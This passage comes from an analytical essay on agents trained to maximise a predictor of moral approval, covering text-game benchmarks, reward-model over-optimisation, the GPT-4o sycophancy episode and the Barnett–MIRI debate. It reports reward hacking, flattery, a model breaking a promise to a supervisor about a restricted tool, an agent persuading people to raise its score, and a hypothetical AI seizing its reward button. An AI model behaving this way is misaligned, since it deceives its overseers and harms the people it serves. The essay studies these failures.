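| CALM alone | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| CALM with the ETHICS-trained veto | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| GALAD (filtered proposals) | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with a veto from a smaller Delphi | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD with a reward penalty from a smaller Delphi | 1.53 | 2.45% |
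| GALAD with an oracle veto | 0.45 | 3.52% |

GALAD did less harm than any other agent without the oracle and made the most progress. Its advertised 25% reduction is in harm per percentage point of progress. Harm itself was 15% lower than with the ETHICS-trained veto. The reward penalty again did worst of the Delphi-based methods and reduced the agent's progress by about a third. But the penalty and the added veto used a version of Delphi with under a billion parameters, so a weaker predictor may explain some of the difference.

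Another comparison shows how much a veto's effect depends on what the agent proposes. The researchers paired the same ETHICS-trained veto with a new proposer, trained on GALAD's larger collection of games without Delphi's weighting. Harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16, close to the level of CALM with no predictor. The new proposer was better at finding commands that work, and evidently many more of the harmful ones got past the veto.

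The team also reversed the weighting so that the proposer favoured commands Delphi rated as bad. The resulting agent scored 2.20 for harm, slightly less than CALM's 2.35. The two agents learned from different data, but if Delphi were good at recognising harm in these games, an agent trained to misbehave should have stood out more. The reversed agent also earned fewer points than GALAD, which the researchers take as evidence that decent behaviour sometimes helps a player.

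### The same act in different words

A small experiment from 2021 tested whether an agent's conduct depends on how its actions are described. The predictor came from *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), which trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. The comic needs no annotators because the character's name supplies the label. The predictor reached 90% accuracy on the comic and about 85% on other kinds of text.

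Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the moral predictor to steer agents in three tiny worlds: a changing room before a match, a bank robbery and a post office. Crowdworkers described each possible action in their own words, and the predictor scored those descriptions. For some agents, the game reward was multiplied by this score. Another agent learned from the unmodified game reward, but the score directly adjusted its choice of action, a form of policy shaping.

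Neither approach worked best in every scenario. In the robbery, beating up an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than asking questions and persuading the robbers to surrender. The agents with the altered reward almost always took the peaceful route, while the policy-shaped agent usually did. In the post office, a clerk who stops to help a customer loses points. Only the policy-shaped agent helped much, and it finished with about 40% of the best score. The others may have helped less because their game reward was multiplied by the moral verdict, and helping earned no game reward to multiply.

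Al Nahian and colleagues then trained agents in the robbery world on three different sets of descriptions. With two of them, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the third, it learned a mixture of peaceful and violent actions, although the available actions were the same in all three. The predictor handled unfamiliar material poorly. On average, its balance of scores was more favourable for making fun of other people than for persuading the robbers to surrender, and it rated walking south as worse than beating the informant.

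And the crowdworkers, unlike the landlord's agent, weren't trying to raise anybody's score.

### What the oracle knows

In Jiminy Cricket, the oracle veto reduced immorality by 3.00 points and the predictor's veto reduced it by 1.23, about 41% as much. Part of this gap comes from the predictor's errors. It answered only 63.4% of a hard set of ETHICS questions correctly. On commands from the games, it scored a randomly chosen immoral command above a randomly chosen other command 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

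Missing information accounts for another part. "I take lamp." describes a theft if the lamp belongs to somebody else, but the predictor's input doesn't include who owns it. The oracle avoids this problem because the students attached their labels to the code that runs when the player takes that particular lamp. A more accurate predictor would still make this mistake if it were given only the same sentence.

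The oracle also has an unfair advantage because it blocks actions using the same labels that later grade the agent. Its score of 0.13 shows that a veto can enforce a set of labels almost perfectly, but not that those labels match what people think. The GALAD researchers investigated this too. They took 210 scenes that the benchmark marks as morally significant and showed each to five crowdworkers, along with the 15 turns leading up to it.

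| Question | Agreement with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Is the scene morally significant at all? | 81% |
| Is the act good or bad? | 67% |
| Good or bad, and for whom? | 50% |
| Good or bad, for whom, and how serious? | 24% |

The workers didn't agree much with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.30 on whether an act was good or bad and 0.17 on the full label. By contrast, two of the benchmark's annotators had agreed on the degree of seriousness 95% of the time in a check of 42 scenarios. The annotators used a rubric that required them to judge each act on its own, so breaking into a house was bad whatever the reason. The workers had read the story and could take the reason into account.

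A predictor that matched these crowdworkers perfectly would therefore fall well short of the oracle. The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 can't be used to estimate how much better agents would behave if predictors of crowd judgment became more accurate.

### Separating kinds of wrong

Later experiments have mostly replaced the single immorality score with several. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Players choose from a list of actions, and separate labels mark killing, deception, theft, other violations and several forms of power-seeking. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports that in the original experiments, agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical safeguards achieved the most and behaved the worst, and GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between success and good conduct. The benchmark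 includes an "artificial conscience", which works like the Jiminy Cricket veto but has separate predictors for immorality, power-seeking and damage to other characters' well-being.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared this conscience with a method that needs no retraining. They took an agent that had learned only to score points and mixed its choices with those of a moral predictor:

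$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{game}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{moral}}(a)$$

$P_{\text{game}}$ gives more probability to actions that are likely to earn points, and $P_{\text{moral}}$ gives more to actions that the predictor rates as free of a particular violation, such as killing. With $\alpha=0$ the agent plays only to win, and with $\alpha=1$ the predictor alone determines its actions. The results are averages over ten games.

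| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Violations of all kinds (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Half and half ($\alpha=0.5$) | 15.6 | 100 |
| Predictor alone ($\alpha=1$) | 11.9 | 95 |
| Oracle alone | 13.1 | 82 |

Of all these experiments, the agent with $\alpha=1$ comes closest to having predicted moral judgment as its goal. It earned no more points than random play, which isn't surprising because its predictor only indicates what to avoid, not what is worth doing. The experiment is also a very mild test of optimisation, because the agent picks one action at a time from a short list, doesn't plan ahead, and favours better-scoring actions without always choosing them.

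Even so, each of these agents guarded against only one kind of violation, and this didn't make it well-behaved in general. The agent guarding against killing killed half as often as a random agent, and the one guarding against deception deceived about a third less, but violations of all kinds fell by only 5% on average. The games often offer a lie as the alternative to a murder, so agents that avoided killing tended to deceive more. Replacing a murder with a lie is an improvement, but it doesn't lower the count of violations.

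The predictors also raised many false alarms. The killing detector was 92.5% accurate and caught 94% of killings, but killings are so rare that its published scores imply only about one in nine flagged actions was a killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because a false alarm only makes the agent more cautious. That is reasonable when the predictor serves as a veto, but when it is the only guide, false alarms determine which harmless action the agent takes. The team also showed that, with the sign flipped, the same predictors pushed killing and deception to more than 160% of the random level, even in agents that had trained with the conscience.

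Sagar also gave agents credit for virtue. The agents, which weigh care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity separately, played five of the Jiminy Cricket games. They scored nearly as high as CALM (6.29% against 6.55%) and showed about a third as much vice for each percentage point of progress. But the comparison favors them because the labels that shaped their choices also measured their conduct, as with the oracle. Those labels came from a language model, and when Sagar checked 150 of them, 19% were entirely wrong.

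One of the errors greatly inflated an agent's care score. In a game called Enchanter, a player who tries to enter a dangerous area gets a warning and has to stay put. The language model labelled this as an instance of care, apparently because the warning protects the player. An agent with the average moral profile of American moderates received a bonus of 2.37 for each such attempt, and it exploited the error more than the other agents did. Its average care score was 2.65 with Enchanter included and 0.0025 without it. This is a small example of Goodhart's law. The agent could exploit the error because it gained value for acts labelled as good, whereas an agent that only lost value for bad acts would have earned nothing from it.

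### Stronger players

The Jiminy Cricket agents earned under 4% of the available points, or a little over 6% on the five games Sagar chose. Agents that get such a short way into the games may lose few points by behaving well. The expert walkthroughs, which avoid most unnecessary wrongs, still accumulate an average immorality score of 22.8, so completing these games evidently requires some acts labelled as wrong. A strict veto on such acts could therefore stop a strong player from ever finishing, even if it doesn't lower a weak player's score.

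Much stronger players now exist. In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), language models played 25 of these adventures for up to 500 steps each and could return to earlier saved positions. GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through on average, and 70.0% with the original hint booklets. *TextQuests* measured progress by story checkpoints, not points, so these figures aren't directly comparable with CALM's, but GPT-5 clearly plays far better, and today's models are stronger than GPT-5.

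These models played without a separate moral predictor. GPT-5's harm score was 17.2 without hints and 21.8 with them. Models that make similar progress can do different amounts of harm. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 both got about 31% of the way through the games, but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. These runs didn't test how a veto would affect either model.

A capable player would also be better able to exploit the predictor's errors. In CALM and GALAD, the proposer was fixed before play began, so the agent could at most learn to choose between phrasings that the proposer already offered. For example, the games treat "carry" and "take" as the same command. If a predictor flagged "I take painting." but passed "I carry painting.", ordinary training would steer the agent towards the second. A language model that writes its own commands could find many more such pairs.

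## What training on predicted approval has done to language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a strong language model to maximise a Delphi-like score, so nobody knows how many favourable phrasings such a model would find. The nearest large body of evidence comes from chatbots, which developers commonly train to write replies that score highly on a reward model, a predictor of human preference. Researchers have measured what happens when this training goes too far.

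In both cases, a predictor learns from people's verdicts and another system then looks for whatever the predictor scores highest, which is the similarity that matters to the fourth premise. The analogy is weaker elsewhere. People who rate chatbots judge how good a reply is, not whether an act is right, and they are often rating answers to their own questions. Developers also combine predicted approval with other training signals, whereas the landlord's agent has no other goal.

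To train a reward model, developers show it a prompt $x$ with a reply $y^+$ that a person preferred and a reply $y^-$ that the person rejected, and adjust it to reduce

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. The penalty shrinks as the preferred reply's score pulls ahead of the other's. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. Developers can use the finished model to pick one of $n$ replies (best-of-$n$ sampling), much as the landlord's agent picks a plan, or they can use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

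### The rise and fall of true quality

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first careful measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy while recording the scores the gold model gave its replies.

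The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original one. Two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early improvement and $\beta$ the later damage, and both differ between methods. The researchers fitted the first curve to results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

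The curves imply that over-optimization is a greater risk with reinforcement learning than with best-of-$n$ selection. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the original quality at twice that distance, but $d$ grows very slowly with $n$. If quality peaked at 1,000 candidates, the formula implies it would return to its starting level at about 50 billion. The reinforcement learning curve returns to the start at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Since $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, training for 2.7 times as many steps as it takes to reach the peak could cancel the whole gain. An agent that picks from a list of plans is therefore in less danger than one trained against the predictor, at least if moral predictors fail in the same way as these reward models.

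The decline was smaller when the proxy was larger or trained on more data, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the trade-off. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data, a failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal.

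Collecting fresh labels during training should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the training into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from 10 rounds to 100 then adds only as much as going from one to 10. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

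In this set-up the gold model is right by definition, so the experiment shows the effects of a prediction drifting away from the crowd but not of the crowd being wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as their main limitation, and mention labellers who choose replies that only appear to match what they want.

### What later measurements have added

How much optimisation can a given amount of data support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

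$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the optimiser may use up. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ replies, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data can't guide any further search.

The formula fitted the experiments very well, although $\log M$ without the square root fitted nearly as well. If the formula also applied to single verdicts, a Norm Bank ten times larger would support only about 8% more improvement. More labels would still help, but they're an expensive way to make a predictor safe for a much stronger agent.

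Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a crowd more like Delphi's. Their gold model learned from votes on Reddit stories and matched the vote on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, then trained story-writing models to score well with those judges. Some judges answered immediately and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the gold model gave a higher rating to the writer trained with the immediate judge. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning may not have caused the difference.

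Higher accuracy also failed to produce a better writer in a cleaner comparison, between two versions of the same reasoning judge. The version taken from partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary for good training but not sufficient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which more accurate reward models didn't yield stronger language models.

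Scoring each reply separately also misses repetition across replies. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the writer's highest-rated version began with the same line. Each story may have deserved its score, but a reader of the whole collection would surely have objected. The landlord's agent could have the same problem with a plan that is harmless once but harmful as a policy, since its predictor also scores one plan at a time. The ranking of the judges also depends on which model is used as the gold standard. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the immediate judges' writers won 42 of the comparisons, which is too close to an even split to show which judges were better.

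All these results use models in place of people. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real ratings of summaries, translations and stories that several people had scored. In most of their tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other people's as the true quality. For gentle optimisation they predict an average quality of

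$$Q(K)\approx Q(0)+A\sqrt{K}+BK$$

where $A$ reflects how closely the proxy and the true ratings agree overall, and $B$ corrects for what happens as the search concentrates on high scores. A negative $B$ means that the gains start to level off. Two proxies with the same overall agreement can have different values of $B$, so an accuracy figure like Delphi's 92.8% doesn't reveal how quickly the benefits will run out.

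Both numbers, estimated from a sample of rated items, predicted the gains on other items better than $A$ alone. But the test only went up to $K=0.10$, which is less optimisation than choosing the better of two replies (about 0.19). The evidence from real people therefore covers only very mild optimisation, and the evidence about strong optimisation comes from simulated people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

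A less controlled example comes from ChatGPT. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users in harmful ways, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

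OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

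The new signal from thumbs ratings may not be the only cause of the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and how it drew on recent data. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

OpenAI's tests also failed to catch the flattery before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those that could block a release measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it has learned to flatter them, because their answers reflect the same kind of approval that the training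 rewarded. The expert testers' judgment was the only evidence that didn't depend on that approval.

OpenAI afterwards said that behaviour problems could block a release even when the numbers looked good. It promised tests for flattery, more weight for hands-on checks and an optional early trial where users could give feedback. These changes affect how people supervise the training, but they don't make users' approval a better measure of a good reply.

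Delphi's annotators had less reason to reward flattery than users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to advice they receive, because the annotators were judging strangers' conduct. This advantage of a Delphi-like score would shrink if a company updated its predictor with ratings from its own customers. For example, a landlord who wants the rent will probably give a thumbs-up to the agent that collects it.

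### Why most models trained this way are still useful

Defenders of predicted approval can fairly reply that GPT-4o drew attention because it was unusual. Developers have used reward models for summarising, answering questions and general assistance, and millions of people find the results helpful and mostly well behaved. Experiments also show that a flawed predictor of approval can improve a model a great deal. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. In the story-writing experiments, a larger judge generally trained a better writer, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer.

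That success depends on conditions that the value-function proposal removes. Developers usually stop training while quality is still rising, or return to an earlier version if it falls. They combine approval with signals that can contradict it, such as whether an answer is correct. They can also withdraw a bad model, as OpenAI did within days. The landlord's agent keeps choosing the highest-scoring plan for as long as it runs, with no other signal to outweigh a mistaken score. Restoring an earlier version of the agent won't return belongings a tenant has already lost.

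The record of chatbots is good evidence for using predicted moral approval as one training signal among several, under supervision, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent whose only goal is to maximize that predicted approval.

### Reinforcement learning on moral judgments

A few recent experiments have trained models directly on moral questions. None used a predictor of crowd verdicts as the reward, but they show how well reinforcement learning can change a model's moral answers.

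Training on predicted approval can substantially change a language model's moral choices. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to work out which action a utilitarian, a duty-based ethicist and a virtue ethicist would choose in 680 dilemmas on which people disagree. They rewarded a small model, Qwen-3-4B, for choosing and reasoning in line with one of these frameworks. On dilemmas it hadn't seen, the model's alignment score (a share between 0 and 1) rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for duty-based ethics. The method works for whichever framework the designer selects, so successful training is not evidence that the target was a good one.

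In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained models on MoReBench, the benchmark with criteria written by moral philosophers. The reward for each answer was the weighted share of desirable criteria it met minus the weighted share of undesirable ones it met. GPT-5 would have been too expensive as a judge, so they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate it. This judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgments about practical dilemmas and 69% of those about applying moral theories. With the best training method, one model's score on the practical dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.67, and another's from 0.44 to 0.69.

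Those gains are large, but they are in the kind of score that the training rewarded. A model could earn them by weighing the dilemma better or by learning to mention every consideration a philosopher might list. Zhang and colleagues also found that high-scoring moral answers resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems did. They conclude that moral training doesn't need special methods to preserve variety. The similarity could also arise because the rubrics favour one style of answer.

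*Consistency Is Not Validity*, from Google DeepMind, tested for this kind of effect. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four 19th-century novels and used a logic solver to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. A version of Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then acted as the judge, comparing them in pairs and choosing the better ones. The judge was reasonable to begin with, agreeing with human raters 78.5% of the time when it reached a settled preference on arguments written by people.

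| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Takes the narrator's side, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's answers became firmer, but its judgment did not improve. Of the style features the researchers tracked, the reward most favoured words like "must" and "should", and their use rose sharply. Answers also grew from 780 words to 1,078 despite a length penalty, because the penalty compared each answer only with the others in its group of eight and so did not count growth shared by the whole group. The researchers describe the change as a new way of speaking rather than a collection of tricks. This may be harder to catch than a trick,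 because readers could easily mistake it for good judgment.

The third row of the table covers personal conflicts from posts asking for everyday advice. In nearly half of the cases, the model sided with whichever party told the story. An impartial crowd that heard both versions couldn't agree with the model both times. The model had this fault before the training began, so the experiment shows only that rewarding good arguments didn't remove it, not where it came from. The fault also matters to users. *Consistency Is Not Validity* cites research by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which a single flattering exchange made people less willing to repair a conflict.

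Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced this fault more than the training did, to 26.8%. But with these examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. That would be a serious weakness in a judge for the landlord's agent, since the agent supplies the framing.

### Learning to please the grader

Training on a score can also change a model's goal. A model might learn to write good code, or it might learn to work out what the grader (the process that scores its output) rewards and produce that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards good code.

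Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while users or the developer prefer the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies then follow their supposed graders, the model is what the researchers call a reward-seeker. They measure the tendency as

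$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants }f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's output shows feature $f$. Instilling the belief through training avoids a problem with simply stating it in the prompt, which is that a capable model may suspect a test.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, the gap changed comparatively little.

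The longer paper on the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes an honesty test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that they reward honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version also broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so it may already have assumed that graders reward finishing.

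These graders were mostly automatic checks on tasks such as programming, not predictors of moral approval, and OpenAI normally adds safety training before release. The result is still directly relevant to the value-function proposal. Reward-seeking is a fault in a chatbot because its developers wanted something other than a high score, but the landlord's agent would be designed to seek reward. If it came to believe that the predictor would give the highest score to a plan the tenant and most other people would hate, it would be working as intended when it chose that plan.

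*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of how training could produce reward-seeking, in which more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own useful habit. Each of these habits is practiced on only one kind of task, but working out what the grader wants helps on all 100, so that habit gets more practice. If real training works like this, broadening a moral agent's training so that its decency generalizes could also strengthen its tendency to seek reward.

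Models can find loopholes without being told to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate flaws, such as a reward the model could tamper with, and reports that models often learned to exploit these flaws.

### Changing the crowd's mind

An agent whose predictor learns from new opinions could also raise its score by persuading people, as with the newsletter about helpful employers. An and Du cite research as evidence that language models can be more persuasive than people on moral questions.

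That doesn't show that an agent could change the views of a whole public, but it might not have to change them much. The imagined newsletter raised approval of telephoning employers from 30% to 90%. If 40% of people already approve of a practice, a shift of 11 points gives it a majority, and a predictor that learns only the most common verdict would then reverse its answer.

The agent would also have to reach the people whose verdicts the developers collect. Developers can make that difficult by choosing people who have had no contact with the agent. Such people are easy to find when the agent works for one landlord, but much harder to find when it is a chatbot that most of the public uses.

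## Whether a more accurate predictor would be enough

Many of the errors described so far come from older models. Delphi could rate a terrible act as acceptable because the sentence describing it ended with a pleasant clause, an error a current language model would rarely make. If predictors keep improving, perhaps the landlord only has to wait for one whose score is accurate enough to maximise.

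The best-known argument for that kind of optimism is Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, addressed it to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all associated with MIRI.

### Barnett's argument

Value identification is the problem of specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones well enough for an AI to optimise it safely. MIRI's researchers used stories to show why this looked hard. In one by Yudkowsky, someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother away from the centre of a burning building, but doesn't specify that she should be unhurt, and the device throws her out. Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

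Barnett's argument has five steps:

1. MIRI's researchers described two separate difficulties: specifying a function that reflects human values, and getting an AI to care about maximising it.
2. They expected the function to be hard to specify mainly because human value is complex, so anyone who writes it out by hand will leave something important out.
3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an average person, and it gives its answers openly.
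4. By the standard implied in MIRI's own writing, the judgment of an average person is adequate.
5. So value identification is easier than MIRI portrayed it, and developers could soon get an adequate value function by asking a later model whether an outcome is good.

The openness in step 3 is essential because an AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use its knowledge. A programmer can feed GPT-4's answers into another system, just as the landlord's agent uses the predictor's score $V$. For step 4, Barnett points out that the burning-building story is about capturing the judgments "you would make", meaning those of an ordinary person rather than a moral genius.

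Barnett claims only that one of the two difficulties has turned out smaller than expected. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value, that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, or that value identification is completely solved.

Barnett also mentions a difficulty that GPT-4's good answers do much less to remove, which early discussions on the forum LessWrong called edge instantiation. The option with the highest score tends to lie at some extreme, where the score no longer matches what its designers meant. An agent told to minimise complaints from tenants might remove their telephones so that they can't call to complain. Complexity is a shortage of information about what people value, and a model trained on much of the internet has plenty of that information. But, as with extremal Goodhart, a few badly overrated outcomes are enough to mislead a maximiser.

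### How well current models predict moral judgments

Later models have made step 3 easier to defend. In the test by Machidon and colleagues, the leading models agreed with the majority 88–89% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. These rates aren't quite comparable, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one other person. If three people each give a yes-or-no verdict and pairs agree 88.1% of the time, each person sides with the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote helps to form it. So the models were close to an average annotator on this test, and possibly a little below. They also agreed with each other more often (91.2%) than the people did, so a second model may be less likely than a second person to catch a mistake.

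Larger models come closer to the crowd, but slowly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, with the preferences people had expressed in the Moral Machine. The distance $D$ from those preferences fell with model size $S$ roughly as

$$D\propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people's preferences, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models, so better training may help more than extra parameters.

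Models now score well above people on some tasks. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scored proposed ways out of dilemmas that seem to offer only two choices, using 14 criteria drawn from three ethical traditions. GPT-5 averaged 89.2 out of 100, and people averaged 74.5. The gap was widest in practical wisdom, where GPT-5 scored 79.4 and people scored 58.8. This supports Barnett's view of what models can do, although inventing a good alternative is a different skill from predicting what most people would say about it.

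There is less evidence that models respond as people do when the circumstances of a case change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested older models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. Some models' choices shifted with context as people's did, even though they matched people's original choices poorly. Others shifted as people did for one kind of change but very differently for another. The landlord's agent chooses which circumstances to mention, so it could exploit a predictor whose predictions were accurate for the basic case but wrong when a detail was added.

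Models can also reach human-like moral judgments while attributing different motives to the people they judge. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) asked about someone who either kept quiet about wrongdoing or reported it internally, to an outside body or in public. People attributed much stronger competitive motives to those who went public than to those who reported internally (3.68 against 1.98 in one sample). The models' moral judgments resembled people's, but the motives they attributed did not. A predictor with this mismatch could go wrong when someone's motive is unusual.

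### Knowing and caring

The MIRI researchers didn't dispute that models could predict moral verdicts. Soares recalled telling people at an AI company in 2021 or 2022 that models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. But Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. So developers have a usable source of moral verdicts much sooner than MIRI had expected, which supports Barnett's argument.

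Yudkowsky denied that accurate prediction made the main problem easier. He said that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to struggle to predict what a person would give a thumbs-up. In his view, the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, and the complexity of value matters because there is more to get in. He compared accurate predictions to smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings if anyone could build it, but better bearings are no reason to expect that anyone can.

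Bensinger explained why an AI might learn about people more easily than it learns to care about them. The faulty reasoning that gives it false beliefs about people will also spoil its work in economics or biochemistry, so training on almost any difficult task helps to correct those beliefs. But an AI that is indifferent to tenants can predict rents as well as one that cares about them, so training it to succeed at ordinary tasks doesn't push it to care.

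The blogger 1a3orn replied that developers decide what training punishes. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad preferences as much as false beliefs. Bensinger answered that an AI with some unrelated goal would earn the same reward if it worked out that pleasing its developers served that goal. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 suggests this is a practical problem too.

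Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a smarter model can represent every goal more easily, including the wrong ones. Suppose a weak model needs 40 bits to specify "what is good for the tenant" and 35 bits to specify "what the grader rewards", while a stronger model needs only 10 and 5. If training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances, both models are $2^5=32$ times as likely to learn the second goal as the first. On this view, better understanding helps only if it makes the right goal simpler relative to the alternatives.

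Barnett answered that, given a usable value function, the AI has to care only about whatever the function returns, which is simple, rather than about human value itself, which is complex. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a function has to exist physically somewhere. If it takes the form of a person who presses a button, a capable AI could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, because checking a plan is usually easier than producing one and developers can use tools with no goals of their own to help them check.

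Some of this dispute doesn't affect the landlord's agent as described. Ordinary program code sends the plans to the predictor and picks the one with the highest score, so no part of the system has to learn to care about the score. But a language model drafts and describes the plans. If that model has aims of its own, it can pursue them by leaving out some plans and describing others favorably, and a more accurate predictor would not prevent this.

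### Whether moral verdicts identify something safe to maximise

Soares had another objection, which applies even if an AI faithfully pursues whatever function it is given. He thought the hard part had always been finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", rather than knowing that you should call 911 when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. The results of pursuing such a concept would stay good however strongly an AI pursued it. Even if an AI answers moral dilemmas as well as a person, that doesn't show that anyone has found one.

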